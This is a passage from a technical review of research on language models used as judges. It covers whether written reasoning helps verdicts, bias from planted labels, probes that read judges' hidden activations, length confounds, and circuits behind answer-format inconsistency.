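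The results from their third format suggest this. The three small judges had to name the better of two responses, and all of them were less accurate without an explanation. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. That is well below guessing, so the drop is probably due partly to Prometheus handling the bare answer format badly, as it did in Girrbach and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two responses in one prompt requires a stronger judge. When the judges instead scored both responses in one prompt, still without an explanation, they regained much of the lost accuracy, possibly because the two scores serve as a small intermediate step.

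### Experiments in which reasons helped

The strongest evidence for written reasons comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SAGE, a test of judges' consistency that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders. SAGE measures how often the judge's preference between two answers changes when their order is swapped, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking of the six answers. The answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

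In the main experiment, judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent in both versions. In the hard version, Qwen3-30B's results worsened by 52%, but DeepSeek-V3's stayed about the same or improved. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to capability. But when both models wrote explanations, Qwen3-30B was slightly more consistent on the hard answers, with swap failures on 41% of pairs compared with 47% for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-30B's consistency may instead have depended more on the written explanation.

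A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures. Across 13 judges, inconsistency correlated strongly with errors on two labeled benchmarks (about 0.8 and 0.9), so the measures help identify which judges are good. But this doesn't show that a particular judge becomes more accurate when an explanation makes it more consistent.

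Feng and colleagues also had a judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced swap failures by 16.1% and contradictions in the ranking by 11.0%. They conclude that without a fixed rubric, a judge changes its criteria depending on which two answers it sees. Writing a new explanation for each pair can bring in new criteria.

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar contrast in mathematics grading. It tests five models on human-graded solutions to problems from the Putnam and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Free chain-of-thought reasoning often made grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with human graders. Reasoning in a prescribed structure often improved agreement compared with grading without reasons, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. The most dependable method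 was a single pass in which the judge explicitly compared the student's solution with a reference answer. It ranked among the top three for all five models, ahead of more elaborate methods such as debate and G-Eval.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested open-weight models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge saw the reference answer and marked another model's solution as correct or incorrect. In one setting it had 10 tokens and gave a one-word verdict, and in the other it had up to 8,192 tokens and reasoned first. Thirteen judges could work in both settings, and each made 64,824 judgements per setting.

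Overall, six judges did better with the short verdict and seven with the long one. Phi-4 scored 89.6% with 10 tokens and 87.2% with reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 77.5% to 86.6% with reasoning. Eight of the 13 judges did better with short verdicts on mathematics, and eight did better with reasoning on tests of common sense and truthfulness. Those counts are weak evidence on their own, since 13 coin tosses give at least eight heads 29% of the time. Some individual gaps are much too large to be chance. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with reasoning.

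But the two settings differed in more than reasoning. The prompt for short verdicts also told judges to look only at the final answer. Laddha and colleagues defined a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference, so this instruction told judges which criterion to apply. A judge that reasoned through a solution and rejected it for a faulty argument would have been counted as wrong if the final answer was correct. The Qwen3 judges also sampled their output when reasoning but not when giving short verdicts.

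*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to reason with similar ordinary models as judges of translations and summaries. On summaries, all four open-weight reasoning models agreed less with human ratings than their ordinary counterparts did, averaged over four criteria. The average rank correlation was 0.351 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.399 for its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. R1 agreed with the human ratings much more than V3 did on whether a summary's facts match the article (0.565 against 0.331), but much less on fluency (0.157 against 0.356).

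The models in each pair differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of written reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini allows a cleaner test, because users can set how much it reasons. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its correlation with human ratings from 0.471 to 0.577 for English–German translations and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese–English ones. It made almost no difference for summaries. But no condition is free of written reasons, because the translation method asks every model to list errors and their severity before giving a score. The test therefore measures the effect of adding more reasoning to a written analysis.

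### Does the effect depend on the task?

Written reasons might help when a judgement can be checked, such as whether a proof is right, and hurt when it is holistic, such as how well a text reads. In the table of results, "higher" means that the measure was higher with reasons, or with more reasoning.

| Study | Task | Judges | Measure | Effect of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scoring one response | Three of 7–8B | Accuracy, weighted score | Lower by 6.6–10.6 points |
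| Wang and colleagues | Scoring one response | GPT-4o | Accuracy, weighted score | Lower by 0.6 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Naming the better of two | Three of 7–8B | Accuracy, weighted | Higher by 4.8–20.9 points |
| Feng and colleagues | Comparing dissimilar answers | Most judges | Consistency | Higher |
| Feng and colleagues | Comparing similar answers | Qwen3-30B; DeepSeek-V3 | Consistency | Higher; none or slightly lower |
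| *Rethinking LLM Judges* | Grading hard mathematics, free reasoning | Five models | Consistency; agreement with humans | Often lower; no clear change |
| *Rethinking LLM Judges* | Grading hard mathematics, structured reasoning | Five models | Agreement with humans | Often higher |
| Laddha and colleagues | Marking mathematics with a reference answer | 13 of 0.6–14B | Accuracy | Lower for 8 |
| Laddha and colleagues | Marking common sense and truthfulness | 13 of 0.6–14B | Accuracy | Higher for 8 |
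| Larionov and colleagues | Rating translations | o3-mini, low to high effort | Correlation with humans | Higher |
| Larionov and colleagues | Rating summaries | o3-mini, low to high effort | Correlation with humans | None |

The results for o3-mini fit the explanation if finding translation errors counts as checkable. Laddha and colleagues' results on mathematics go against it, as do the ratings of factual consistency in summaries, the most checkable of the four criteria. On this criterion, reasoning helped in two of Larionov and colleagues' five model pairs, but agreement was lower with reasoning in the other three.

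The most useful test is within Wang and colleagues' data, because the same judges assessed the same material in different formats. RewardBench has a section of mathematics and code and another of ordinary chat. When Llama had to choose the better of two responses, removing the written explanation lowered its result by 13.7 points on mathematics and code but raised it by 2.5 on chat. Mistral's results were similar. This pattern fits the view that explanations help more when answers can be checked. But when the same two judges scored one response at a time, removing the explanation improved results on both kinds of task, and Llama gained more on mathematics and code (11.7 points) than on chat (6.8). Changing the format alone reversed the effect on checkable material.

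So whether a task is checkable matters less than how much work the verdict requires beyond a single pass through the model. Mathematics is checkable, but a judge given the reference answer may only need to match two numbers. A small judge has much more to do when comparing two long arguments. This explanation fits most of the table, but it was made after the results were known, and it doesn't predict which judges need the extra steps.

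The benefit of removing explanations also depends on how the verdict is read from the model. Removing them improved Wang and colleagues' judges much less when only the most probable score counted. Feng and colleagues and Laddha and colleagues looked only at final written verdicts, so they could not have seen most of the benefit of keeping the distribution of possible verdicts wide.

Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at tasks where deliberating in words makes people perform worse, and found that a chain of thought can hurt models too. This is the closest parallel to the jam study, although the tasks did not involve judging the quality of text. The parallel would be most direct for judgments that depend on taste, but the experiments above include few of these.

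### Do the reasons produce the verdict?

When a judge model writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons may have produced the verdict, or they may justify a leaning it had before it started writing.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to separate these by planting false information. In most of their experiments, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so neither was meant to be better. They labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older, extractive program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with official-looking but meaningless badges. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared the summaries with and without labels.

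The judges followed three procedures. In the first, they gave a verdict and then a short explanation. The second also asked them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, judges first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict. They could not change these notes, and had to base their scores and then their verdict on the notes alone.

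In one test, a judge saw false labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. Depending on the judge, it changed its verdict in 76–85% of cases under the first procedure, 76–82% under the second, and only 5–22% with fixed notes. The content of the two summaries stayed the same throughout, so changes in content could not explain the reversals.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the labels. None of the conditions asked the judge to reconsider without showing it new labels, and a model may change its answer because a correction suggests that the first one was wrong. There is some evidence that this happened. Without the correction, false labels hardly moved verdicts under the first procedure towards the summary they were supposed to favour. If the judges had not followed the false labels, abandoning them can't explain why about 80% of verdicts changed.

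The second procedure is also a poor test of reasoning. Its instructions mention criteria, but the published prompt's output format still puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may have written no analysis before deciding. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the padding had the largest effect under this procedure. The share of verdicts for the padded summary rose by 9–14 percentage points, compared with 4–11 under the plain procedure and at most 2 with fixed notes. If the judge wrote no analysis first, that could explain why the criteria gave so little protection against padding.

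The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues counted an explanation as following a label if its wording was closer to a description of what that label would suggest. When the verdict was unchanged, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25–35% of Llama's followed the label, compared with at most about 10% for the other three judges. They also report that explanations changed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this would mean that the new explanation was close to the opposite of the old one, which is implausible for two accounts of the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

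The results suggest that labels can change the reasons a judge gives without changing its verdict, at least in some small models. They also suggest that collecting evidence before any verdict makes later pressure less effective. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. Stable notes may also be biased, because a judge that already leans towards one summary can select quotations that favour it.

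### Verdicts that ignore or repeat the reasons

*Cherry-pick Override* describes a case where the judge's own written evidence did not determine its verdict. The judges read evidence about a factual claim and could say that it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset labeled "conflicting", GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side 44 times and Claude Sonnet 5 45 times, although the prompt strongly encouraged them to report conflicts.

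In a second query, with a fresh context, the judges had to decide whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra now identified the conflict in 29 of its 44 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45. Where they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively. Two other judges often missed conflicts that they had reported earlier, so we can't learn much about them from this query.

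In another condition, the judges listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 27 of the claims the dataset labels "conflicting", and on 18 of those it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33 and had listed opposing evidence on 23 of them. A judge may reasonably dismiss a weak objection it has listed, and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels. Even so, the evidence a judge lists doesn't determine its verdict.

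The verdict token, by contrast, seems only to repeat the conclusion already stated in the prose. When gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict, the probability it gave to the verdict it wrote had a median of 1.000 over 279 responses and never fell below 0.99998. On the 57 claims where it wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens. These figures don't show whether the model reached its conclusion while writing the prose or defended it from the first sentence.

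The length of the reasoning doesn't show whether it affected the verdict either. Larionov and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning about texts they scored low. Listing more errors takes more words and should lower the score, but a bad first impression could also make a judge look for more errors. A better test is to interrupt the chain of thought at several points and ask for a verdict at each. Tapwal and colleagues mention earlier work that used early answers and changes in confidence this way to study models' reasoning. The reasons probably added little if the first and last verdicts match and confidence barely changes, but they contributed to the verdict if it changes after the judge finds an error.

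### Finding the first judgement of a judge that reasons

To get a model's judgement before it reasons, researchers usually ask the same model for a verdict alone, but this changes the instructions, and some models can't comply. Laddha and colleagues had to exclude three Phi-4 reasoning models from their comparison because they used all 10 allowed tokens on reasoning before reaching a verdict. When a model can comply, its immediate verdict shows how it judges when told not to reason, which may differ from any leaning it has when it begins a chain of thought.

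Another way to get a graded signal is to have the judge reason several times and look at how its verdicts split. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* counts how often a judge picks each side or declares a tie, and uses a small set of labelled examples to learn how to interpret each pattern of votes. A 5–4 split and a 9–0 split give the same majority verdict, but this method can treat them differently. It gave more reliable judgements than standard voting on benchmarks for translation and for systems that score responses. The split recovers some of the uncertainty that a single chain of thought doesn't show, but it requires running the judge many times. It also measures variation only among verdicts reached after reasoning, so it can't replace a reading taken before the judge has written anything.

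## Reading quality from a judge's hidden activations

A judge computes the probabilities of its verdict tokens in its last layer. The earlier layers hold many more numbers, called hidden activations, and researchers can test whether these separate good answers from bad ones better than the verdict does. All the judges in this section are open-weight models.

### How researchers build a probe on a judge

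Suppose a researcher has 500 pairs of answers and knows which answer people preferred in each pair. For each pair, she writes a prompt that contains both answers and ends where the verdict should come. She runs the judge on the prompt once and records the activations at the last position in every layer. Then she swaps the two answers and repeats the process.

The second run cancels position bias. Say the judge's margin for answer A over answer B would be $d$ if position played no part, and the judge adds a bonus $b$ to whichever answer comes first. The margins for A in the two runs are

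$$m_{\text{A first}} = d + b, \qquad m_{\text{A second}} = d - b$$

and their average is $d$. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, but the average still leans slightly towards A. This average needs no labels, so a probe has to beat it, and not just a single verdict, to justify the cost of labelling.

Mukherjee and Sitaram turn the activations into inputs for a probe in two ways. The first, known as the logit lens, applies the judge's final decoding step to every layer, as if the network ended there. This gives one margin per layer, so a judge with 40 layers yields 40 numbers for each pair. The second compresses the activations themselves into 48 numbers that capture as much of their variation as possible, which keeps information that the margins leave out.

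The probe itself is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ so that the probabilities match the human labels. For a 40-layer judge with 24 billion parameters, the probe on margins has 41 parameters. The researcher fits the probe on four fifths of the pairs, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this with a different fifth held out each time until every pair has been tested. As a control, she repeats the whole procedure with the labels shuffled. Accuracy should then fall to about 0.5, and a much higher figure would suggest information is leaking from the test pairs into training.

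### Earlier work on judges' activations

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, showed that a probe can do without labels. They gave a judge two texts and added a sentence stating that the better one was Choice 1. Then they ran the same prompt with the sentence ending in Choice 2. For each pair of prompts $i$, they took the difference between the activations at the final token,

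$$\Delta_i = (\phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+) - (\phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the activations and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are their averages over all prompts ending in 1 and in 2. Whatever the two prompts share cancels out, and subtracting the averages removes the fixed difference between the tokens "1" and "2". Maiya and colleagues assumed that what then varies most from one $\Delta_i$ to the next is whether the added sentence fits the model's own assessment. Their unlabelled probe is simply the direction in which the differences vary most.

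They tested chat models of 0.5 to 123 billion parameters from four families on six datasets of summaries, short stories and common-sense reasoning. The unlabelled probes agreed with the reference labels better than prompted verdicts did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The prompted verdicts were averaged over both orders of each pair, so a constant preference for one position can't explain the difference. Labelled probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still on these datasets, and for the Gemma 2 models they beat fine-tuning the judge on the same number of examples. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, probes with and without labels both reached an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 combines two kinds of error, and 1 is perfect).

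*Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAGER, a method that keeps the judge's own scoring scale and needs no trained probe. The judge scores a single response, and LAGER combines the logits of the possible scores across layers instead of using only the last layer's. Lai and colleagues combined layers because they had found in preliminary work that middle and upper layers often agree with human ratings better than the last layer does. They report gains of up to 7.5% over the best alternative, and LAGER matched or beat methods that use written reasoning without using any itself.

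Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* whether small models register more about quality than they can express. Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to mathematics and science problems, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as logic and fluency. The researchers then trained probes on the hidden activations of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict those scores, usually from fewer than 100 examples per score. The probes did far better than the same small models prompted for a score, and in many cases came close to DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating a text takes much less capacity than writing one.

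But DeepSeek-V3 assigned the target scores, so the results show that a large model's scores can be predicted from a small model's activations. The final classifiers Li and colleagues chose from also included random forests and small neural networks, which can learn considerably more from the labels than a linear probe can. This weakens their argument that a probe is too simple to supply the judgement itself.

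### Fifty judges on eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram's study is the largest of its kind and the only one discussed here to test whether length and other surface features explain a probe's advantage. It covers 64 open-weight models, 50 of which judged pairs of answers. These came from 21 model families and ranged from SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, to Mixtral 8x7B.

The accuracies given earlier, 0.456 for the judges' verdicts and 0.846 for the probes, come from LLMBar-adversarial, where the worse answer looks better. For example, one answer might follow the instruction in a plain sentence while the other is longer and more polished but does something else. Even after averaging over both orders of the answers, 72% of the judges did worse than guessing. On the easy part of LLMBar, the same judges had a median accuracy of 0.89.

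The table gives average accuracy for all eight benchmarks. The second column shows how well a classifier predicts the human label from only the lengths of the two answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Single verdict | Verdict, both orders | Probe on margins | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar-adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
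| RewardBench (easy) | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The probe on margins beat the single verdict on every benchmark, by 0.117 on average, and in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark. The average gain is still 0.108 when the researchers treat each family as one unit, so the result doesn't depend on a few families with many members.

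Averaging the verdict over both orders, which needs no probe, accounts for 0.048 of this gain. The probe adds the remaining 0.069, nearly all of it from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar-adversarial. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF (a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness), the probe on margins did slightly worse than the averaged verdict.

### The surface-confound score

RewardBench 2 and LLMBar-adversarial are also the two benchmarks where length predicts the label best. Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy of the length-only classifier the surface-confound score, and propose using it to decide whether reading a judge's activations is worth the effort. Across the eight benchmarks, the score's rank correlation with the probe's gain over a single verdict is 0.90. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one is left out, and the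 score from one run predicted the gains in a second run even better (0.95). In a model of all 400 combinations, a benchmark with a score of 0.8 has an expected gain about 0.16 higher than one with a score of 0.5. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading the activations when the score is about 0.75 or more.

They attribute the correlation to the effect of length on verdicts. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so on a benchmark where the longer answer is usually worse, the verdict is often wrong and a probe has more errors to correct. But the rival explanation predicts the same correlation. Wherever length predicts the label, a probe trained on the labels can learn to use length, and would then be more accurate than the verdict even if the judge had no information about quality.

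The rival explanation also has some support. On the two most confounded benchmarks, the length-only classifier beats the probe on margins, by 0.80 to 0.758 on LLMBar-adversarial and by 0.96 to 0.907 on RewardBench 2 even when the probe reads the full activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that the classifier would make a poor judge because it needs labels from the benchmark it is scoring and falls to chance where length carries no signal. The first objection also applies to their probes, which need labels from the benchmark they score.

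Their controls are a better answer. Before fitting the probe, they removed whatever part of the activations could be linearly predicted from nine surface features, including length, position, and the use of lists, headers and bold type. This correction lowered the probes' accuracy on LLMBar-adversarial to 0.686 (0.507 with shuffled labels), but all 50 judges still beat their own shuffled controls. A linear correction can miss more complicated effects of length, so it helps that they also tested a subset of pairs balanced for length. On that subset, the probe's accuracy was 0.684 and the averaged verdict's was 0.482.

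That difference of 0.20 is the fairest measure of the gap on LLMBar-adversarial. It is about half the headline difference between 0.456 and 0.846, but still large. On RewardBench 2, the surface features alone predict the labels 98% of the time, and once they are removed, the probe does only 0.086 better than with shuffled labels.

### Whose standard of quality does the probe apply?

Even a signal that survives these controls may reflect the labels' standard of quality rather than the judge's own. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a crisis of confidence over this problem in early research on probes, which often left it unclear whether a result reflected what the model had represented or what the probe had learned.

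The shuffled-label test shows that a probe can't reach 0.686 by memorising noise. It doesn't show whether the probe's standard of quality came from the judge's activations or from the labels, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else. A probe that had learned its whole standard from the real labels would also fall to 0.5.

On LLMBar-adversarial, much of the probe's accuracy seems to come from its training labels. Without a trained probe, the margin favours the wrong answer at every depth of the network, and averaging the margins of all layers gives an accuracy of only 0.461. The trained probe reaches 0.758 with only these margins as input, so it must have learned from the labels which layers to rely on and which to count in reverse. The judge may still have a better ranking of its own, stored in a middle layer in a form that the final decoding step can't read.

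Maiya and colleagues' unlabelled probes are the best evidence on the other side, because they can't have learned a standard from labels. They also transferred well when fitted on one of six datasets, using Llama 3.1 70B, and applied to the other five. Whichever dataset the unlabelled probe came from, it scored 0.77 on one set of news summaries and 0.98 or 0.99 on choosing the sensible ending of a short story. The unlabelled probes' directions were also similar across datasets. Labelled probes from different datasets pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and their scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. These results are what we would expect if the unlabelled probes had found something general in the model while the labelled ones had partly learned patterns specific to each dataset.

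They ran a similar test on LLMBar, fitting both kinds of probe on its ordinary pairs and testing them on the adversarial ones. Accuracy fell for probes and prompted verdicts alike, but it fell much less for the probes on all but one of the adversarial subsets. The probes were fitted without labels from pairs designed to make the worse answer look better, so they can't have learned from the labels that the plainer answer is better in such pairs.

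The unlabelled method has two weaknesses. First, someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "better", although a handful of labels would be enough. Second, the method measures how the model processes a verdict that the researchers wrote into the prompt, so it may only read the judge's existing preference with less noise rather than find knowledge that the verdict lacks.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's transfer tests are less encouraging. In one, they fitted a probe on the margins of 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth without using any of that judge's labels. The probe's accuracy on LLMBar-adversarial was 0.08 higher than that of the judge's own verdicts, but still well below 0.6. It was 0.01 lower on JudgeBench and 0.03 lower on RewardBench 2. The labels came from the same benchmark, so the test shows that judges have similar patterns across their layers but can't show where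 the standard came from. Adding length to the inputs raised the gain on LLMBar-adversarial to 0.32, which they rightly set aside as mostly an effect of length.

Probes mostly transferred poorly to new benchmarks. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 0.29 on RewardBench 2, and probes beat the judge's verdict on only one of eight benchmarks they were not trained on. A probe trained on several datasets together did transfer, with a gain of 0.03. So a judge's activations seem to separate better answers from worse ones without labels, but much of the large gap on LLMBar-adversarial depends on labels from that benchmark.

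### Scoring one answer at a time

Mukherjee and Sitaram expected no gain from activations when a judge scores a single answer against a rubric, because there is no second answer whose length or position could bias the comparison. They tested this on 80 answers each from Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages. As they predicted, the probe did no better than the judge's stated score.

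However, the stated scores had almost no relation to the human scores either. Their average correlation was –0.006 on Samiksha and 0.013 on Pariksha, compared with 0.017 and –0.053 for the probes. If the verdict had expressed everything the judge had registered about quality, both correlations should have been clearly above zero. The languages may have been too hard for these judges, or 80 noisy scores may have been too few to fit a probe. Judges can do better on similar material. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 judges on two Indic benchmarks agreed with humans 58–66% as much as humans agreed with each other on subjective rubrics, and came closer to human agreement on a rubric with a verifiable answer.

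Other work does find gains for single answers, which LAGER was designed to score. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses a judge's activations and rating logits to learn how the judge's ratings differ from human ratings, then corrects the activations at one layer. It aims to match the whole spread of human ratings, including disagreement. Among the compared methods that leave the judge's weights unchanged, its scores had the highest correlation with average human scores. Because the method learns from human ratings, this result is not evidence that the judge had the right standard to begin with.

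Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile their result with LAGER's by proposing that activations help whenever the error enters at the output stage. Such errors can come from surface features or from badly calibrated scores. For the latter, they cite Girrbach and colleagues' finding that probes recover a signal where a judge's output logits are miscalibrated. Their proposal is plausible, but the surface-confound score detects only errors from surface features, so it can't be used to predict whether activations will help with single answers.

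### What the probe's judgements are good for

A probe can be used to decide when a judge should abstain and leave the case to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by sorting cases by confidence, measuring accuracy on the most confident share, and averaging the result over all possible shares. On LLMBar-adversarial, this average was 0.822 using the probe's confidence and 0.431 using the verdict's margin. Most of this difference exists because the probe was more accurate even without abstention (0.758). But the verdict's 0.431 is lower than its accuracy on all pairs, so the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the verdict's margin was a slightly better guide than the probe's confidence.

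With a target of at least 90% accuracy, the probe could decide every pair on RewardBench 2 and 88% of pairs on the easy RewardBench. It sent every pair on the hard, subjective benchmarks to a person. A company that follows this policy would save work mainly on kinds of text for which it already has labels and knows the probe performs well.

A probe of a judge's hidden activations can also produce labels for training. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled answer pairs using the judge's verdicts, the probe and human preferences, and trained a small model on each set of labels by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. They then tested each model on new pairs from the same source, measuring how often it favoured the answer people preferred.

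| Pairs | Judge | Trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-adversarial | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar-adversarial | Qwen2.5 7B | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2 9B | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

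In the first row, probe labels closed about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels, but the test had only 80 pairs. The gains on RewardBench 2 are small, and the last one disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. On both sets, a model could do well by learning to favour whichever length tends to win, and the comparison includes no model trained on labels from length alone. The results show that the probe's labels match human labels better on these benchmarks, but not whether the trained models learned to write better answers.

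Anyone with enough labels to train a probe could also use them to improve the judge itself. Averaged over four judges and three benchmarks, the raw verdict's accuracy was 0.550. With 256 labels, accuracy was 0.634 for the probe and 0.724 after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. The probe beat full fine-tuning in a separate test with a 24-billion-parameter judge and 3,349 labels (0.753 against 0.659). But that fine-tuning used default settings and made the judge worse than before, mainly because its accuracy on safety questions dropped from 0.716 to 0.569. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that probes beat well-tuned training. The probe's clear advantages are that it takes little compute and can't damage the judge.

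### Where in the network the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges to find out which ones affect the verdict. They first ran a judge on a pair with the answers swapped and stored its activations at the last position. Then they ran the pair in its original order and replaced the activations at one depth with the stored ones. They tried ten depths and recorded the shallowest one at which the edit changed the verdict for most pairs.

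The edit worked at a median depth of 0.58 of the way through the network, or about layer 23 of 40. The margin first matched the final verdict at about 0.91, or layer 36. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the edit worked at a shallower depth than the one where the margin matched the verdict. So by the middle layers, the last position already carries information that later layers use for the verdict, in a form that the final decoding step can't yet read. These depths are rough because the researchers tested each judge on only 8 to 12 pairs. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the verdict formed later, at 0.9 or more of the network's depth.

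This edit replaces everything at the last position, including information about which answer came first, so it can locate what decides the verdict but can't isolate a sense of quality. How early an edit could change a judge's verdict was also almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much that judge's probe gained.

Maiya and colleagues tested more directly whether judges use the features their probes find. They prevented Llama and Gemma judges from writing along the probe's direction in any layer, and measured how well the judges did on MT-Bench. The F1 score changed by at most 0.03, which they count as evidence that the judges don't use those features. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may store the same information in several directions and a probe finds only one. They also suggest that a model may use different features to produce a verdict than to assess one already in the text,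 as in their prompts.

Interventions on bias had clearer effects. A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, contribute to the judges' position bias. Switching off the most influential heads reduced this bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads that Mukherjee and Sitaram had chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. A common shortcut estimates each component's direct contribution to the verdict's logits without intervening. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured effects, because 82% of the effect was indirect, through other components.

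Length bias lies along a direction in the judges' activations. Removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to –0.11, a slight bias the other way, but agreement with human labels stayed the same. If the judges had a correct assessment that the length preference merely overrode, removing the preference should have improved their verdicts. Length bias therefore does not seem to be what stops the judges from using the information that the probe recovers.

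### One evaluation behind several answer formats

The required answer format may also hide what a judge has computed. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B compare two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The paper proposes that a judge computes one evaluation in its middle and late layers, and that separate components near the end translate it into each answer format. The inconsistency would then come from the translation.

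The researchers studied five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on five tasks, including grammar, sentence similarity, restaurant and shop reviews, and preferences between chatbot answers. For each task, they compared prompts that should get a high rating with similar ones that should get a low rating, and estimated which connections inside the model carried the difference. Restoring at most 200 of these connections recovered nearly the whole difference in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. They did the same for prompts that asked for a category, such as yes or no, instead of a rating. They call the components that both formats shared the Latent Evaluator.

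Switching off the shared components made the ratings collapse. It also damaged the models' factual knowledge, but in four of the five models it generally did less damage than switching off as many random components. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared components, and to 20% without the random ones. Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the shared components, and only to 56% without the random ones. In that model, judging and recalling facts appear to use many of the same components.

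The most direct test of the proposal transfers an evaluation from one format to another. Feldhus and colleagues stored the activations of the shared components while a model processed a text that deserved five out of five. They then inserted those activations while the same model answered a yes-or-no question that it would otherwise have answered with no. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer flipped to yes in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks and in 66% on the reviews. The answer usually didn't flip in the other models. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in at most 25% of cases on any task. Gemma-3-27B changed its answer in 97% of cases on sentence similarity but in no more than 5% on the other tasks.

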